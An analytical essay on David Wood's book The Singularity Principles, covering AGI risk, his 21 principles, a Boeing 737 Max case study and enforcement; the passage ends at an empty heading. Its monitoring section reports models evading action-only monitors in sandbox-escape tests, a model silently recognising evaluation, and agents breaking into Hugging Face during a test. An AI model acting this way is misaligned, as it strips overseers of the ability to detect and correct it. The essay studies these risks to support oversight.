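# David Wood's The Singularity Principles

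## Origins and the case for the principles, 2008 to 2022

*The Singularity Principles: Anticipating and Managing Cataclysmically Disruptive Technologies* is a 2022 book by the futurist David Wood. It sets out 21 recommendations for managing very powerful technologies, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human thinking across all fields. The recommendations range from questions to ask before a project begins to legal means of stopping one. Before presenting them, Wood spends about half the book arguing that the world needs them soon.

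### Wood and the book's publication

Wood came to the subject from the software industry. According to Infoshare's conference profile, *David Wood*, he co-founded the smartphone software company Symbian in 1998 and has organised around 300 public meetings since March 2008 as chair of London Futurists, a discussion group with more than 9,000 members. He has also served as executive director of Transpolitica, a think tank that aimed to find "tomorrow's solutions to today's most pressing political problems" (Transpolitica, 2015). Transpolitica's website hosts the text of the book.

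Wood traces the principles to discussions at London Futurists meetings, which began in 2008. In the preface to *The Singularity Principles*, he writes that he refined them year by year as the discussions kept returning to two possible futures. One is lasting plenty for everyone, which he calls sustainable superabundance, and the other is catastrophe brought on by technology. The list first appeared, under its present name, in the last chapter of *Vital Foresight*, a 642-page book published in 2021. Wood then decided that it needed a short book of its own.

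Wood put a draft of a little over 50,000 words online on 8 June 2022, asked for comments and planned to release the book in July (Wood, 2022, *Pre-publication review*). He kept revising it for at least a few days, since Transpolitica's *Endnotes* include an article dated 12 June. On 31 July, Di Berardo (2022), in *The Singularity Principles*, told readers of the Millennium Project, a futures research network, that Wood had just published the book. Wood co-chairs the network's UK branch.

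### What Wood means by the Singularity

In the preface, Wood defines the Singularity as the emergence of AGI and the transformation of the human condition that comes with it. A later chapter, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, gives a stricter, four-part definition. The Singularity is an unprecedented break in human history, it is triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", it takes at most a decade once begun, and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee.

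These two versions describe slightly different events. AGI matches human ability, whereas the four-part definition requires superintelligence, Wood's term for AI that exceeds human ability in every field of reasoning. He can treat them as one event only because he thinks superintelligence is likely to follow AGI quickly, and that expectation needs its own argument.

Other writers use "singularity" differently. At Singularity University, a training organisation, it means roughly the disruption of a business by a fast-improving technology, as when digital photography displaced film. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean a period in which people become mainly technological beings. Wood stays closer to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control, and to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 compared the future beyond that point to the centre of a black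 hole. Wood leaves machine consciousness out of his definition because he thinks the danger comes from what a system can do, not what it feels. Following the novelist David Brin, he distinguishes a positive singularity, in which ordinary people share freely in the advances, from a negative one, in which technology leaps ahead in ways that people alive today would find loathsome.

The principles also cover existing technologies. Wood applies them to nanotech, biotech, infotech and cognotech (technology that alters the mind), known together as NBIC. He explains why in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*. Misuse of powerful technology, or runaway climate change, could bring down society before anyone builds AGI. A lesser breakdown could leave AGI to emerge from a damaged and quarrelsome world, which makes a flawed AGI more likely. And a disaster that spared civilisation might still kill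 millions of people. Wood believes one set of methods can deal with all these risks. This breadth makes the principles abstract, because a rule that has to fit a new drug, a new material and an AGI cannot be very specific about any of them.

### Ten observations about technology

The case for having principles rests on Transpolitica's *Ten essential observations*, which concern technology in general. Wood presents them as a list, but they form an argument. Breakthroughs come at unexpected times and have unexpected uses. Developments in separate fields interact, and laws, institutions and public attitudes shift in response, which makes prediction even harder. More powerful technology also makes errors more harmful. A stray firework can start a serious fire, but a nuclear bomb destroys a city. Society will therefore keep facing large effects that it did not foresee. Normally it could learn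 from each mistake and carry on, but Wood argues that some failures would be too vast for any recovery, so society has to avoid them in the first place.

Wood does not think developers can be trusted to avoid harmful outcomes unprompted. He argues that competitors in a race cut corners, hide their progress and spread doubt to distract observers. Past good results don't guarantee future ones once circumstances change. Good intentions do harm when they are based on a mistaken understanding, and they can give way under pressure. Wishful thinking leads suppliers to disbelieve reports of side effects, so they deceive themselves as well as the public. Even an honest developer may count higher profit as a good result when the neighbours who suffer the consequences do not.

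All this makes a good case for foresight, but a weaker one for any particular set of rules. Wood himself grants that clumsy regulation can speed the spread of dangerous technology, so each principle needs its own justification.

### The control problem and the alignment problem

In Transpolitica's *Special complications with artificial intelligence*, Wood describes difficulties specific to AI, starting with familiar ones such as biased training data and "black box" systems whose inner workings are a mass of numbers that nobody can explain. Systems that each work as intended can also go wrong together. In his example, one online bookseller repeatedly set its price for a book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the book ended up on sale for $23,698,655.93. Future systems could also improve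 themselves, which might magnify a hidden defect, and deceive deliberately, which gets easier with intelligence.

Wood then describes four ways in which a sufficiently influential AI could cause a global catastrophe:

- a fault in implementation, so that an action has a different result from the one the system calculated;
- a fault in design, so that the system pursues a badly specified goal;
- a change of goals as the system evolves, much as human beings came to act against the gene-spreading instincts that evolution gave them;
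- interference by hackers, who reconfigure a system that had good goals.

Preventing these means solving at least one of two problems. The control problem is whether people could restrain, correct or switch off a system more intelligent than they are. Wood compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. He reviews several technical remedies and finds each inadequate; the headings in Transpolitica's *Extended table of contents* include full verification of the software, an off switch, tripwires, confinement and hard-wired ethical principles. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* gives his general reasons: inventors have often missed the side effects of their inventions, a system far more intelligent than its makers may depart from its programming, and once an AGI is effectively all-powerful, it is too late to resist it.

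The alignment problem is whether people can build such a system to behave well even if they cannot control it. Transpolitica's *The AI Alignment Problem* opens with the difficulty of writing rules for such a system. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law would oblige a robot to go and deal with malnutrition all over the world.

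Human flourishing is also hard to measure directly, so an AI would have to use a proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with it. But according to Goodhart's Law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Managers who earn bonuses on quarterly results learn to shift sales between quarters, and an AI could do something similar on a far larger scale. Wood gives the deliberately crude example of a system that is told to reduce cancer and does so by eliminating 90% of humanity. He concedes that no AI will be "that stupid" but says the real danger lies in subtler cases, where nobody notices that a requirement was left out until the system has ignored it.

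People disagree about abortion, taxation, free speech and much else, so an AI that asks them before acting may have to decide before they agree. Wood answers that even an AI clever enough to know what people would approve of may foresee the harm and go ahead anyway, because explicit metrics drive its decisions and those metrics don't cover the harm.

No single technical fix would therefore be enough. Perfect verification might remove implementation faults, but it would not correct a bad goal. Better security might keep hackers out but leave the other three dangers in place. Wood wants better mathematics and hardware as part of the answer, alongside company organisation, economic incentives, law and political oversight. He also says that the search for a technical fix is arguably a distraction. That claim is harder to accept, because an inspector can enforce a safety standard only if somebody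 knows how to meet it.

In Transpolitica's *No easy solutions*, Wood also rejects some non-technical shortcuts. He argues that buyers' preference for safe robots would not guarantee safety, because a robot with a spotless record can fail in new circumstances and some customers will still buy cheaper, less reliable ones. A colony on Mars would offer no refuge from a superintelligence intent on finding it. He has two objections to merging human brains with AI. AI might improve far more than the brains attached to it (his hypothetical figures are a thousandfold and tenfold), and a human with superhuman intelligence could be just as dangerous as a machine.

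### The Singularity Shadow

Wood argues that many experts dismiss the danger partly because enthusiasts have discredited the subject. He calls seven of the enthusiasts' habits the Singularity Shadow: timescale determinism, outcome determinism, hyping, risk complacency, term overloading, anti-regulation fundamentalism and preoccupation.

Timescale determinism means confidently naming a date for the singularity. The usual date is 2045, which comes from projecting the growth of computing power until a cheap computer matches the combined capacity of all human brains. Wood objects that hardware is useless without the right software, that software advances in jumps, and that a war or an economic collapse could set progress back. A fixed date also encourages fatalism in people who might otherwise try to influence the outcome. He instead gives odds of around 10% for AGI by 2030 and around 50% by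 2050.

Anti-regulation fundamentalism, the belief that governments always lag behind technology and do harm when they interfere, concerns Wood just as much, because his principles end in legal enforcement. To show that regulation can work, he points to car safety rules, the removal of lead from petrol, the ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the pasteurisation of milk. In those cases, though, the harm was visible and regulators could correct their rules over the years. His own argument about failures that can't be recovered from implies that AGI may not allow that. Finally, preoccupation is the neglect of all nearer problems on the grounds that AGI will dwarf them. Wood replies with his reasons for including NBIC.

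In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood rightly calls it a bad error of reasoning to dismiss the whole idea because some of its supporters exaggerate. But with the Shadow, he only answers critics who have been put off by those supporters, not critics who dispute the idea's central claims.

### The case for urgency

Wood gives three reasons for acting immediately in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*. First, AGI could arrive as early as 2030, although he finds a date before 2050 more credible. Second, even if AGI takes much longer, the world may need decades to adopt the principles, as it has with climate change. Third, the principles would be useful for NBIC technologies in any case.

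His dates were not extreme for 2022. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* reports that in June of that year, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in October 2028 and a more demanding version, which also had to assemble a model car from written instructions, in April 2038. Wood's even odds by 2050 were more cautious than either forecast, allowing for differences in definition.

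To show that progress need not stall, Wood lists 15 ways in which AI might improve, including synthetic training data, larger language models, brain-like chips and quantum computing. The last is to combine approaches. He counts 16 separate approaches and correctly finds 120 possible pairs, but then says that adding a third approach takes the number over five thousand. The correct figure is 560 triples, or 680 pairs and triples together. The error doesn't weaken his case, because the number of possible combinations doesn't show how many of them would work.

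Another argument concerns the abilities that AI still lacked. If there are seven, a research project aimed at one of them might fail, or it might deliver only that one. It might also deliver several at once if the abilities are related. If each ability has a 70% chance of being solved by a certain date, and the seven are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%. If one discovery would solve all of them, the chance is 70%. Someone who multiplies the separate chances can therefore be badly wrong about the date. Wood does not claim to know which case holds, and he concludes that nobody can safely rule out an early date or guarantee a late one.

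Wood draws an analogy with Christopher Columbus, who put the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan at around 3,700 km when the accepted figure was closer to 20,000 km. The experts were right, but Columbus still reached land in five weeks because there was a continent that neither side knew about. Similarly, Wood says, critics may be right that current methods will not lead to AGI and still miss some "Artificial Unexpected Intelligence" along the way, which might then speed up progress towards AGI. The analogy is a good warning against certainty, but it is weak evidence about AI, because such lucky discoveries are rare and the voyages that make them are more likely to be remembered.

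In a "fast take-off", the step from AGI to superintelligence might take months or weeks. Wood takes up the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Wood says the argument assumes only that further improvements are possible and that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence. Those assumptions support the eventual arrival of superintelligence but not the speed, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis of rapid self-improvement rests on undersupported assumptions about growth. Wood allows that slow hardware experiments could delay the process, but he calls it reckless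 to presume that they will. Because he is arguing for precaution under uncertainty, Thorstad's objection lowers the probability he can claim for a fast take-off without removing the reason for care.

### How the forecast looks in late 2026

In his chapter on urgency, Wood named three abilities that AI apparently lacked in 2022: learning a new concept from a few examples, using common sense to resolve ambiguity, and telling whether one of two correlated things causes the other. As of December 2026, AI largely has all three.

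A leading model shown two or three examples of an unfamiliar rule will usually apply it to the next case, although it generally retains what it learned only for that conversation. Models also routinely show what Wood calls common sense, such as knowing from context which of two people "she" refers to. The causal item needs more care, because people generally can't identify a cause from a correlation alone. They rely on background knowledge or run an experiment. Models now use background knowledge when they explain that hot weather lies behind both ice cream sales and drownings, Wood's own example, and AI agents design and run experiments in software.

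Wood also quoted five tests from the AI researcher Gary Marcus. AI systems now regularly do two of the tasks, writing long programs from plain instructions and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, though not to the flawless standard Marcus set. A third task, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, is a test of robots, so progress with text and code does not show whether a machine could do it.

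The way the gaps closed supports Wood's point about independence better than it supports his dates. The three abilities came largely from one line of work, the training of large language models, which was fourth on his list of 15. He had expected successors to the 2020 model GPT-3 to appear to have more common sense, though he insisted that GPT-3 had no genuine understanding. Quantum computing and brain-like chips played no comparable part. Within months of publication, Wood (2022) remarked in *Rethinking* that the capabilities of new models often surprised observers.

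Better common sense also changes the alignment argument, because a model that understands what people mean by "reduce cancer" is unlikely to misread the request as Wood's imaginary system did. His harder point still holds, because a system can understand what people want and still act on something else.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that Elon Musk has argued the same since January. Both claims are premature by Wood's definition, which requires AI to be superior across the board. Musk bases his claim on AI being "already superhuman at many things". Both men also run companies that sell AI, which is one of the motives Wood gives for hyping. Still, three of Wood's gaps have mostly closed in four years and 2030 is still ahead, so his 10% chance of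 AGI by that date now looks much too low, though his advice not to rule it out has held up better.

The same Axios report describes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues leaving to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. The company is pursuing the feedback loop that Good described, but nobody yet knows whether take-off will be fast, with the loop running in weeks rather than years.

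## The seventeen principles for planning, designing and building technology

Wood sorts the 21 principles into four areas, listed in Transpolitica's *The principles in depth*. Six help a team analyse a project's goals and likely outcomes, six describe a good technical solution, five concern how developers behave, and four deal with updating and enforcing the list. A project team could follow most of the first seventeen on its own, but a few need legislators or public money.

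### Goals and outcomes

Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes* begins with how projects gain momentum. People on a prestigious project carry on when they ought to stop because they feel loyal to their colleagues, worry about their pay and careers, and believe they are racing a rival. Wood recommends doing the hard thinking before the project starts and repeating it regularly afterwards.

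Wood's principle "Question desirability" is that a team should write down the outcomes it wants before it chooses a technology. Engineers call the outcomes requirements and the methods solutions. In one of Wood's examples, the requirement is fewer extreme weather events, and one solution is to remove greenhouse gases from the air faster. A team that considers only that solution may end up pursuing risky geo-engineering without looking at the alternatives. Wood also wants the team to check whether people agree that the outcome is good.

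"Clarify externalities" extends the assessment of a project's harms and benefits to people outside it. The harms include pollution and cultural disruption, and the benefits include effects like the protection that vaccinated people give to the unvaccinated.

The next two principles concern reviewers. "Require peer reviews" calls for outside analysts with no ties to the team, and "Involve multiple perspectives" adds experts in law, economics and human factors, from varied backgrounds, to the scientists and engineers. The team and its sponsors must take "proper account" of what the reviewers say, but the reviewers don't necessarily get a veto. A team could therefore claim to have complied if it answered every objection but changed nothing. Wood accepts that a team might do without outside review if its project is similar enough to earlier ones.

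"Analyse the whole system" means considering everything the technology might interact with, including the natural environment, public attitudes and other inventions. For example, removing an unpleasant predator may let its prey multiply and strip the vegetation, and an AI that behaves well today may behave differently once hostile AIs are around. Nobody can do this analysis completely, as Wood acknowledges in his observations about technology, so in practice the principle is a duty to look for interactions rather than to foresee them all.

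### Fat tails

The sixth principle, "Anticipate fat tails", is the most mathematical. A probability distribution has fat tails if extreme results are far more common than a bell curve predicts. On a bell curve, results more than three standard deviations (three "sigma") from the average turn up about three times in a thousand. Someone who took one measurement a day would wait over a million years, on average, to see a result more than six sigma away.

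Wood compares this with what happened to banks. The economists John Taylor and John Williams looked at the gap between two benchmark rates for loans between banks, the overnight rate and Libor, and calculated its average and standard deviation from December 2001 to July 2007. On 9 August 2007 the gap was seven standard deviations above that average, and by 20 March 2008 it was sixteen above. If the gap had followed a bell curve, the average wait for a day like the one in August would have been about a billion years. For a day like the one in March, it would have been a number of years with 55 digits. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said in August 2007 that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

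The bell curve failed because it depends on many influences being independent of one another. Suppose a loss is the sum of 100 influences of equal size. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 10 times that of a single influence. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, it is 33 times. A loss that looked like a ten-sigma event is then roughly a three-sigma one. If the correlation appears only in a crisis, data from calm years won't reveal it.

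The bank figures don't prove that the gap had a fat-tailed distribution all along. The baseline covers less than six years, which is too short to show how often very rare events happen, and the crisis may have replaced one distribution with another. Either way, the calm years were a poor guide to what came next, which is enough to support Wood's point.

A new technology has no such baseline, so nobody can calculate its sigma. Planners can still ask what could make many things fail together, and whether society could recover if they did. Wood advises them to avoid monocultures, look for hidden connections and rethink the plan wherever there is reason to expect fat tails, but he doesn't say how strong that reason has to be.

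### What a good solution looks like

Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* covers the next six principles. "Promote resilience" favours systems that correct or contain errors rather than tipping into a destructive state. Wood cites an early example, the governor on James Watt's steam engines, a pair of spinning weights that slowed an engine when it ran too fast. He would suspend any plan for new technology until someone has reviewed the technology's resilience, which is one of the few definite rules in the list for halting work.

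"Promote verifiability" applies before release. The developer must show that the specification meets the requirements, with no dangerous gaps, and that the product meets the specification, with no dangerous bugs. "Promote auditability" applies once the product is in use. Someone must be able to monitor its performance in real time, with alarms for anything unexpected.

A hospital pump that delivers a drug needs both verification and auditing. Verification would establish before sale that the software can't exceed the dose limit and that the limit is right for children as well as adults. Auditing would record each dose on the ward and raise an alarm if one looked wrong. It might catch a problem that nobody had imagined, but only after it had started, so auditing is little use against a failure that happens too fast for anyone to respond.

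The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses these words differently. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes auditing a model before release and monitoring it in operation, so its "audit" is closer to Wood's "verify".

Wood would reject any system that people can't monitor. He wants legal sanctions for owners who could monitor their systems but don't, or who ignore the alarms.

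Wood expects most products to fall short of these ideals, so he includes the principle "Clarify risks to users". Suppliers should disclose biases in training data, weaknesses in the algorithm and security holes, both to ordinary users and to developers who build the product into something larger. "Clarify trade-offs" covers cases where two ideals conflict. For example, if two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a lender generally can't approve the same share of each group while holding everyone to the same standard of risk. Wood wants suppliers to point out such trade-offs and, where appropriate, let users choose.

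### Opaque systems and the exception for AI

Under "Reject opacity," developers should be wary of technology whose workings they don't understand. Taken strictly, this principle would rule out nearly all modern AI and much of medicine. Bayer introduced aspirin in 1897, for example, but nobody understood how it worked until 1971.

Wood therefore accepts that opacity can be an "allowable weakness" for a while, as long as people monitor the system and can deal with failures before they become ruinous. If a failure might escalate faster than anyone could intervene, developers should reject the system until they can accurately explain what happens inside it. They should also resist moving an opaque system from a setting where its failures are manageable to one where they are not. Aspirin passes this test easily because doctors can watch for side effects and one patient's bad reaction doesn't spread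 to the next.

The leading AI models of December 2026 are still opaque in Wood's sense. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, long aimed to understand them fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) explains a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team.

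Researchers have partial tools for explaining what happens inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to describe a snapshot of a model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The descriptions grew more informative with training. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not faithful description, so a fluent account could still be wrong, which is the worry behind Wood's demand for true explanations. The researchers checked their findings by other methods.

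Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in even very large models. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to know what the whole model will do in a new situation.

The case for using these models rests on monitoring. Developers usually have another AI read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models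 were also more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it relies on two imperfect proxies. Lindsey shares this concern. Anthropic already runs monitors that read a model's internal activity, but his team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

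Monitoring also has to be switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI has an interest in that version of events, but if it is right, the cause was poor auditing rather than a limit of the technology.

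Whether today's models qualify for the exception depends on how people use them. A chatbot that drafts a letter qualifies because someone can read the letter before sending it. An agent that runs code for days with internet access qualifies only if a monitor is running, covers enough of the agent's activity, and leaves somebody time to act. Nobody can currently guarantee all three conditions, and the trend is in the wrong direction. Taken literally, Wood's position is stricter still, because he rejects opaque systems whenever "there are risks" of a failure escalating beyond control, however small those risks are.

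### Responsible development

The five principles in Transpolitica's *Responsible development* shift the focus from the product to the people who make it. "Insist on accountability" targets developers who knowingly or recklessly cut corners, and the licence terms that let them disclaim all responsibility for the damage. Wood wants laws that reward safe methods and are regularly checked for loopholes. He also wants officials to be well paid and protected from vindictive lawsuits.

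"Penalise disinformation" applies the same idea to false statements about technology. In Wood's example, a company's audit finds a fault and the company insists that nothing needs investigating. The penalty would depend on how much damage the falsehood could do.

"Design for cooperation" is meant to stop a race in which everyone skimps on safety. Wood suggests public funding for open standards, a review of intellectual property rules, and preferential terms for companies that share their algorithms as open source without restriction. The last suggestion makes sense for a safety tool but is dangerous for a powerful AI model. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of them may remove its safeguards, a risk Wood mentions under "Clarify risks to users".

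In "Analyse via simulations", Wood asks developers to stress-test products in virtual environments before using them in the real world. He concedes that no simulation will anticipate everything, but he doesn't discuss the added difficulty that an AI model may recognise a test and might behave better because of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, believed that it was under evaluation without saying so.

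Finally, "Maintain human oversight" requires a team of people to review and approve what AI systems propose during development. Several independent AIs may also check the proposals, but people make the final decision on anything serious or contentious. Wood wants them to practise deciding without AI, for instance in role-playing exercises, so that they keep the skill. His stated reason for oversight is that AI is limited in its general understanding "for the time being". That reason gets weaker as AI improves, and his arguments about control and alignment give a better one.

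### The Boeing 737 Max

Wood's book doesn't apply all seventeen principles to any single case. The failure of the Boeing 737 Max would be a suitable case. Wood discussed it in June 2024 on his blog, dw2, as one of the real events in *Dateline: 1st January 2036*, a fictional look back at warnings that humanity ignored.

In Wood's account, Boeing responded to competition from Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737. Safety checks showed that the new design could become unstable in rare circumstances, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever it calculated that the aircraft was about to stall. Faulty sensor readings could trigger it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

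The official source for checking this is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation* (2020), blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report also lists production pressure among the main causes and describes competition from a new Airbus model.

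That supports the outline of Wood's story but not all of it. He writes that the FAA "turned a blind eye" to safety concerns. The regulator was lax, but it was also partly uninformed. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

Wood did not match the case to his principles, so the matching here is independent of him. Five breaches look clear:

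- **Require peer reviews.** Boeing's own employees carried out some of the certification work, so the reviewers were not independent.
- **Analyse the whole system.** Wood counts human expectations as part of the system, and Boeing expected pilots to cope with a malfunction in software they didn't know about.
- **Promote resilience.** A bad sensor reading could make MCAS force the nose down, and safety then depended on the pilots reacting quickly enough.
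- **Promote verifiability.** Boeing relied on faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would respond, as Business Jet Traveler reports, so the specification had a dangerous hole in it.
- **Clarify risks to users.** Boeing kept what it knew about MCAS from the people who had to fly the aircraft.

Other principles apply less clearly. Boeing may have breached "Question desirability" by committing too early to modifying the 737, but reusing a proven design is often sensible. "Reject opacity" hardly applies, because MCAS's makers understood it, even though it was hidden from pilots. "Penalise disinformation" covers what the committee called a "culture of concealment", but governments have the duty to penalise, so the principle can't by itself show what Boeing should have done.

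"Maintain human oversight" fits the crashes least well, which is odd because they are remembered for software that overpowered the pilots. Wood's principle covers who approves an AI's proposals while a product is being developed, but not who should have final control when it is in use.

The case also shows a weakness in the exemption from peer review. The committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the Max as the 12th derivative of the 737. Boeing could have argued that the project was familiar enough to need no outside scrutiny, even though the danger lay in one of the Max's differences from earlier 737s.

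### What the list adds to safety engineering

Much of the list is already ordinary good practice in engineering. Engineers separate requirements from solutions, verify designs, build in safe responses to failure and test under stress. The aviation industry had these practices and a regulator before the Boeing 737 Max, but they did not prevent that aircraft's two fatal crashes.

Wood's additions are mostly at the edges of established safety practice. He asks whether a project should go ahead, a question that an engineer working to a specification may never get to ask. He treats ruin as a separate category from ordinary harm, so a good average record is not enough. He also puts a company's public statements and legal terms on the same list as its designs. This suits the case of the Boeing 737 Max, where concealment did as much damage as bad engineering. The list could also be useful in new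 fields that have no safety tradition.

Safety engineering often sets numerical limits where Wood uses adjectives. Aviation guidance, for example, says that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Wood never says how similar a project must be to skip review, how likely a ruinous failure must be before developers reject an opaque system, or what counts as taking "proper account" of an objection. A company and its critics could therefore cite the same principle and reach opposite conclusions.

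Wood does not rank the principles for cases where they conflict. For example, telling users about a security hole may also alert attackers, and a long review may let a less careful rival get ahead. A list this broad has to leave such details to specialists, but someone must write specific rules before an inspector could use any of the principles to stop a project.

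## Enforcement and the question of banning AGI in the 2022 book

Wood's last four principles are meant to get developers to follow the other seventeen. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, he writes that they can be seen as "the most important in the entire set", because without them the list might be only wishful thinking.

### From consensus to a halt

"Build consensus regarding principles" calls for wide public discussion, so that people regard the list as their own. Wood expects the list to change and suggests testing each principle with the same questions that the list recommends asking about technology. People discussing "Reject opacity", for instance, would ask whether it is desirable, who else it affects and what might go badly wrong if everyone followed it.

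"Provide incentives to address omissions" applies when a team can't meet a principle because it lacks skills or resources. The remedies include training, equipment, staff transfers and different financial rewards. In Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood adds that public money will probably have to pay for much of this work, because experts on a company's payroll may not be independent enough.

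If the remedies fail, "Halt development if principles are not upheld" applies. Developers must stop work on the technology if there is any principle they can't adequately carry out and something blocks attempts to fix that. Taken literally, this treats every principle alike, so an incomplete notice to users could stop a project just as an uncontrollable AI could. A team might also have to stop because of someone else's failure, since a few of the principles need public funding or new laws. Wood probably doesn't intend either result, but he gives no scale for how serious a failure is.

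Finally, "Consolidate progress via legal frameworks" would write parts of the list into law, with penalties like those companies already face for breaking rules on workplace safety, advertising and financial reporting.

### The Toyota analogy

Wood expects the halting principle to shock people, and he defends it with an example from Toyota. Any production-line worker who noticed a serious problem could pull a cord to stop the line. Output fell in the short term, but the attention each fault received improved quality and reliability later.

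The Toyota comparison supports stopping to fix a fault, but Toyota itself gained from doing so. Car buyers notice reliability and will pay for it, so the firm that bore the cost also got much of the benefit. Its stoppages were also short, because engineers could usually fix the fault. An AI laboratory that halts over an unsolved alignment problem might wait for years while a rival carries on, and most of the people it protects will never be its customers. Wood accepts that companies may see a halt as a serious disadvantage. He also weakens the analogy in Transpolitica's chapter on easy solutions, where he notes that a product can satisfy its seller, its buyer and its users and still do terrible damage to everyone else.

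Suppose, using invented figures, that halting would cost a laboratory 10 units of profit, while carrying on would create an expected loss of 100 units for the world, of which the laboratory would bear 2. Although halting would be better for the world, the laboratory would be 8 units better off carrying on. A fine would change its decision only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeded 8 units. The fine would therefore have to exceed 40 units if that chance were 20%, but only 10 units if it were 80%.

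Enforcement therefore depends heavily on detection, which helps explain why monitoring is such a large part of Wood's plan. Someone must also be able to stop an AGI project before it causes a catastrophe, because fines may not deter a company that expects AGI to make it rich enough to pay them. Fines are also useless if the catastrophe leaves no court to impose them.

### Law and democratic politics

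Wood proposes using law, with strong public backing, to restrain companies that won't stop. He expects them to resist, because their investors are counting on a decisive lead and they have enough money to win over politicians. He thinks only democratic politics can match them. His main precedent is American antitrust law, which from the 1890s onward curbed the power of large companies in railways, steel, tobacco, oil and telecommunications.

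The Standard Oil case shows that elected governments can defeat very rich companies, but that doing so can take a long time. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court did not order the company's break-up until 1911. Governments may not have 21 years to bring AGI under control, since it could do more harm than high oil prices.

In Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics*, Wood returns to the objection that regulation does more harm than good. He grants that rules can slow domestic companies while foreign ones race ahead, and that the biggest companies may "capture" regulators and use the rules against smaller competitors. He still concludes that the world needs better regulators rather than fewer rules. He wants more technologists in government, weaker political parties and a "superdemocracy" in which technology improves public decisions. His suggestions include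 live fact-checking of politicians, randomly chosen citizens' assemblies, and a "House of AI" that would comment on proposed laws.

Some of these ideas might work, but AGI could easily arrive first. The House of AI proposal is also circular, because it would need trustworthy AI to help write the laws that are supposed to make AI trustworthy. Wood admits that reforming politics is "a tall order" but says he sees no real alternative.

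### Spreading the rules from the G7 to the world

In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, Wood describes how the rules would spread. A first group of countries would agree to them. He suggests this could be the G7, seven large, rich democracies. The group would then impose economic sanctions and other restrictions on any outside country whose technology projects don't comply. Eventually, every country would join.

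Sanctions are most likely to work on a country that needs the group's trade more than it wants the project. A small country that imports its computer chips may be in that position, but a major power that expects AGI to bring it military or economic dominance is less likely to be. China, the main rival of the United States in AI, is also outside the G7. The scheme is weakest at the start, when members bear the burden of complying and most of the world does not. Wood recognises that a disaster in one country could harm all the others, so a long period of partial membership is dangerous. Sanctions may also take years to work, which is too slow for a project that is nearly finished.

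Enforcement requires knowing what is happening inside countries that never agreed to inspection. "Reliable action against noncompliance", one of Wood's six factors for the success of the principles, therefore involves "pervasive surveillance" and international cooperation to cut off resources from "maverick elements" anywhere in the world. He argues that this would also encourage voluntary compliance, since people follow rules more readily when they know that others can't gain by breaking them.

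### Trustable monitoring

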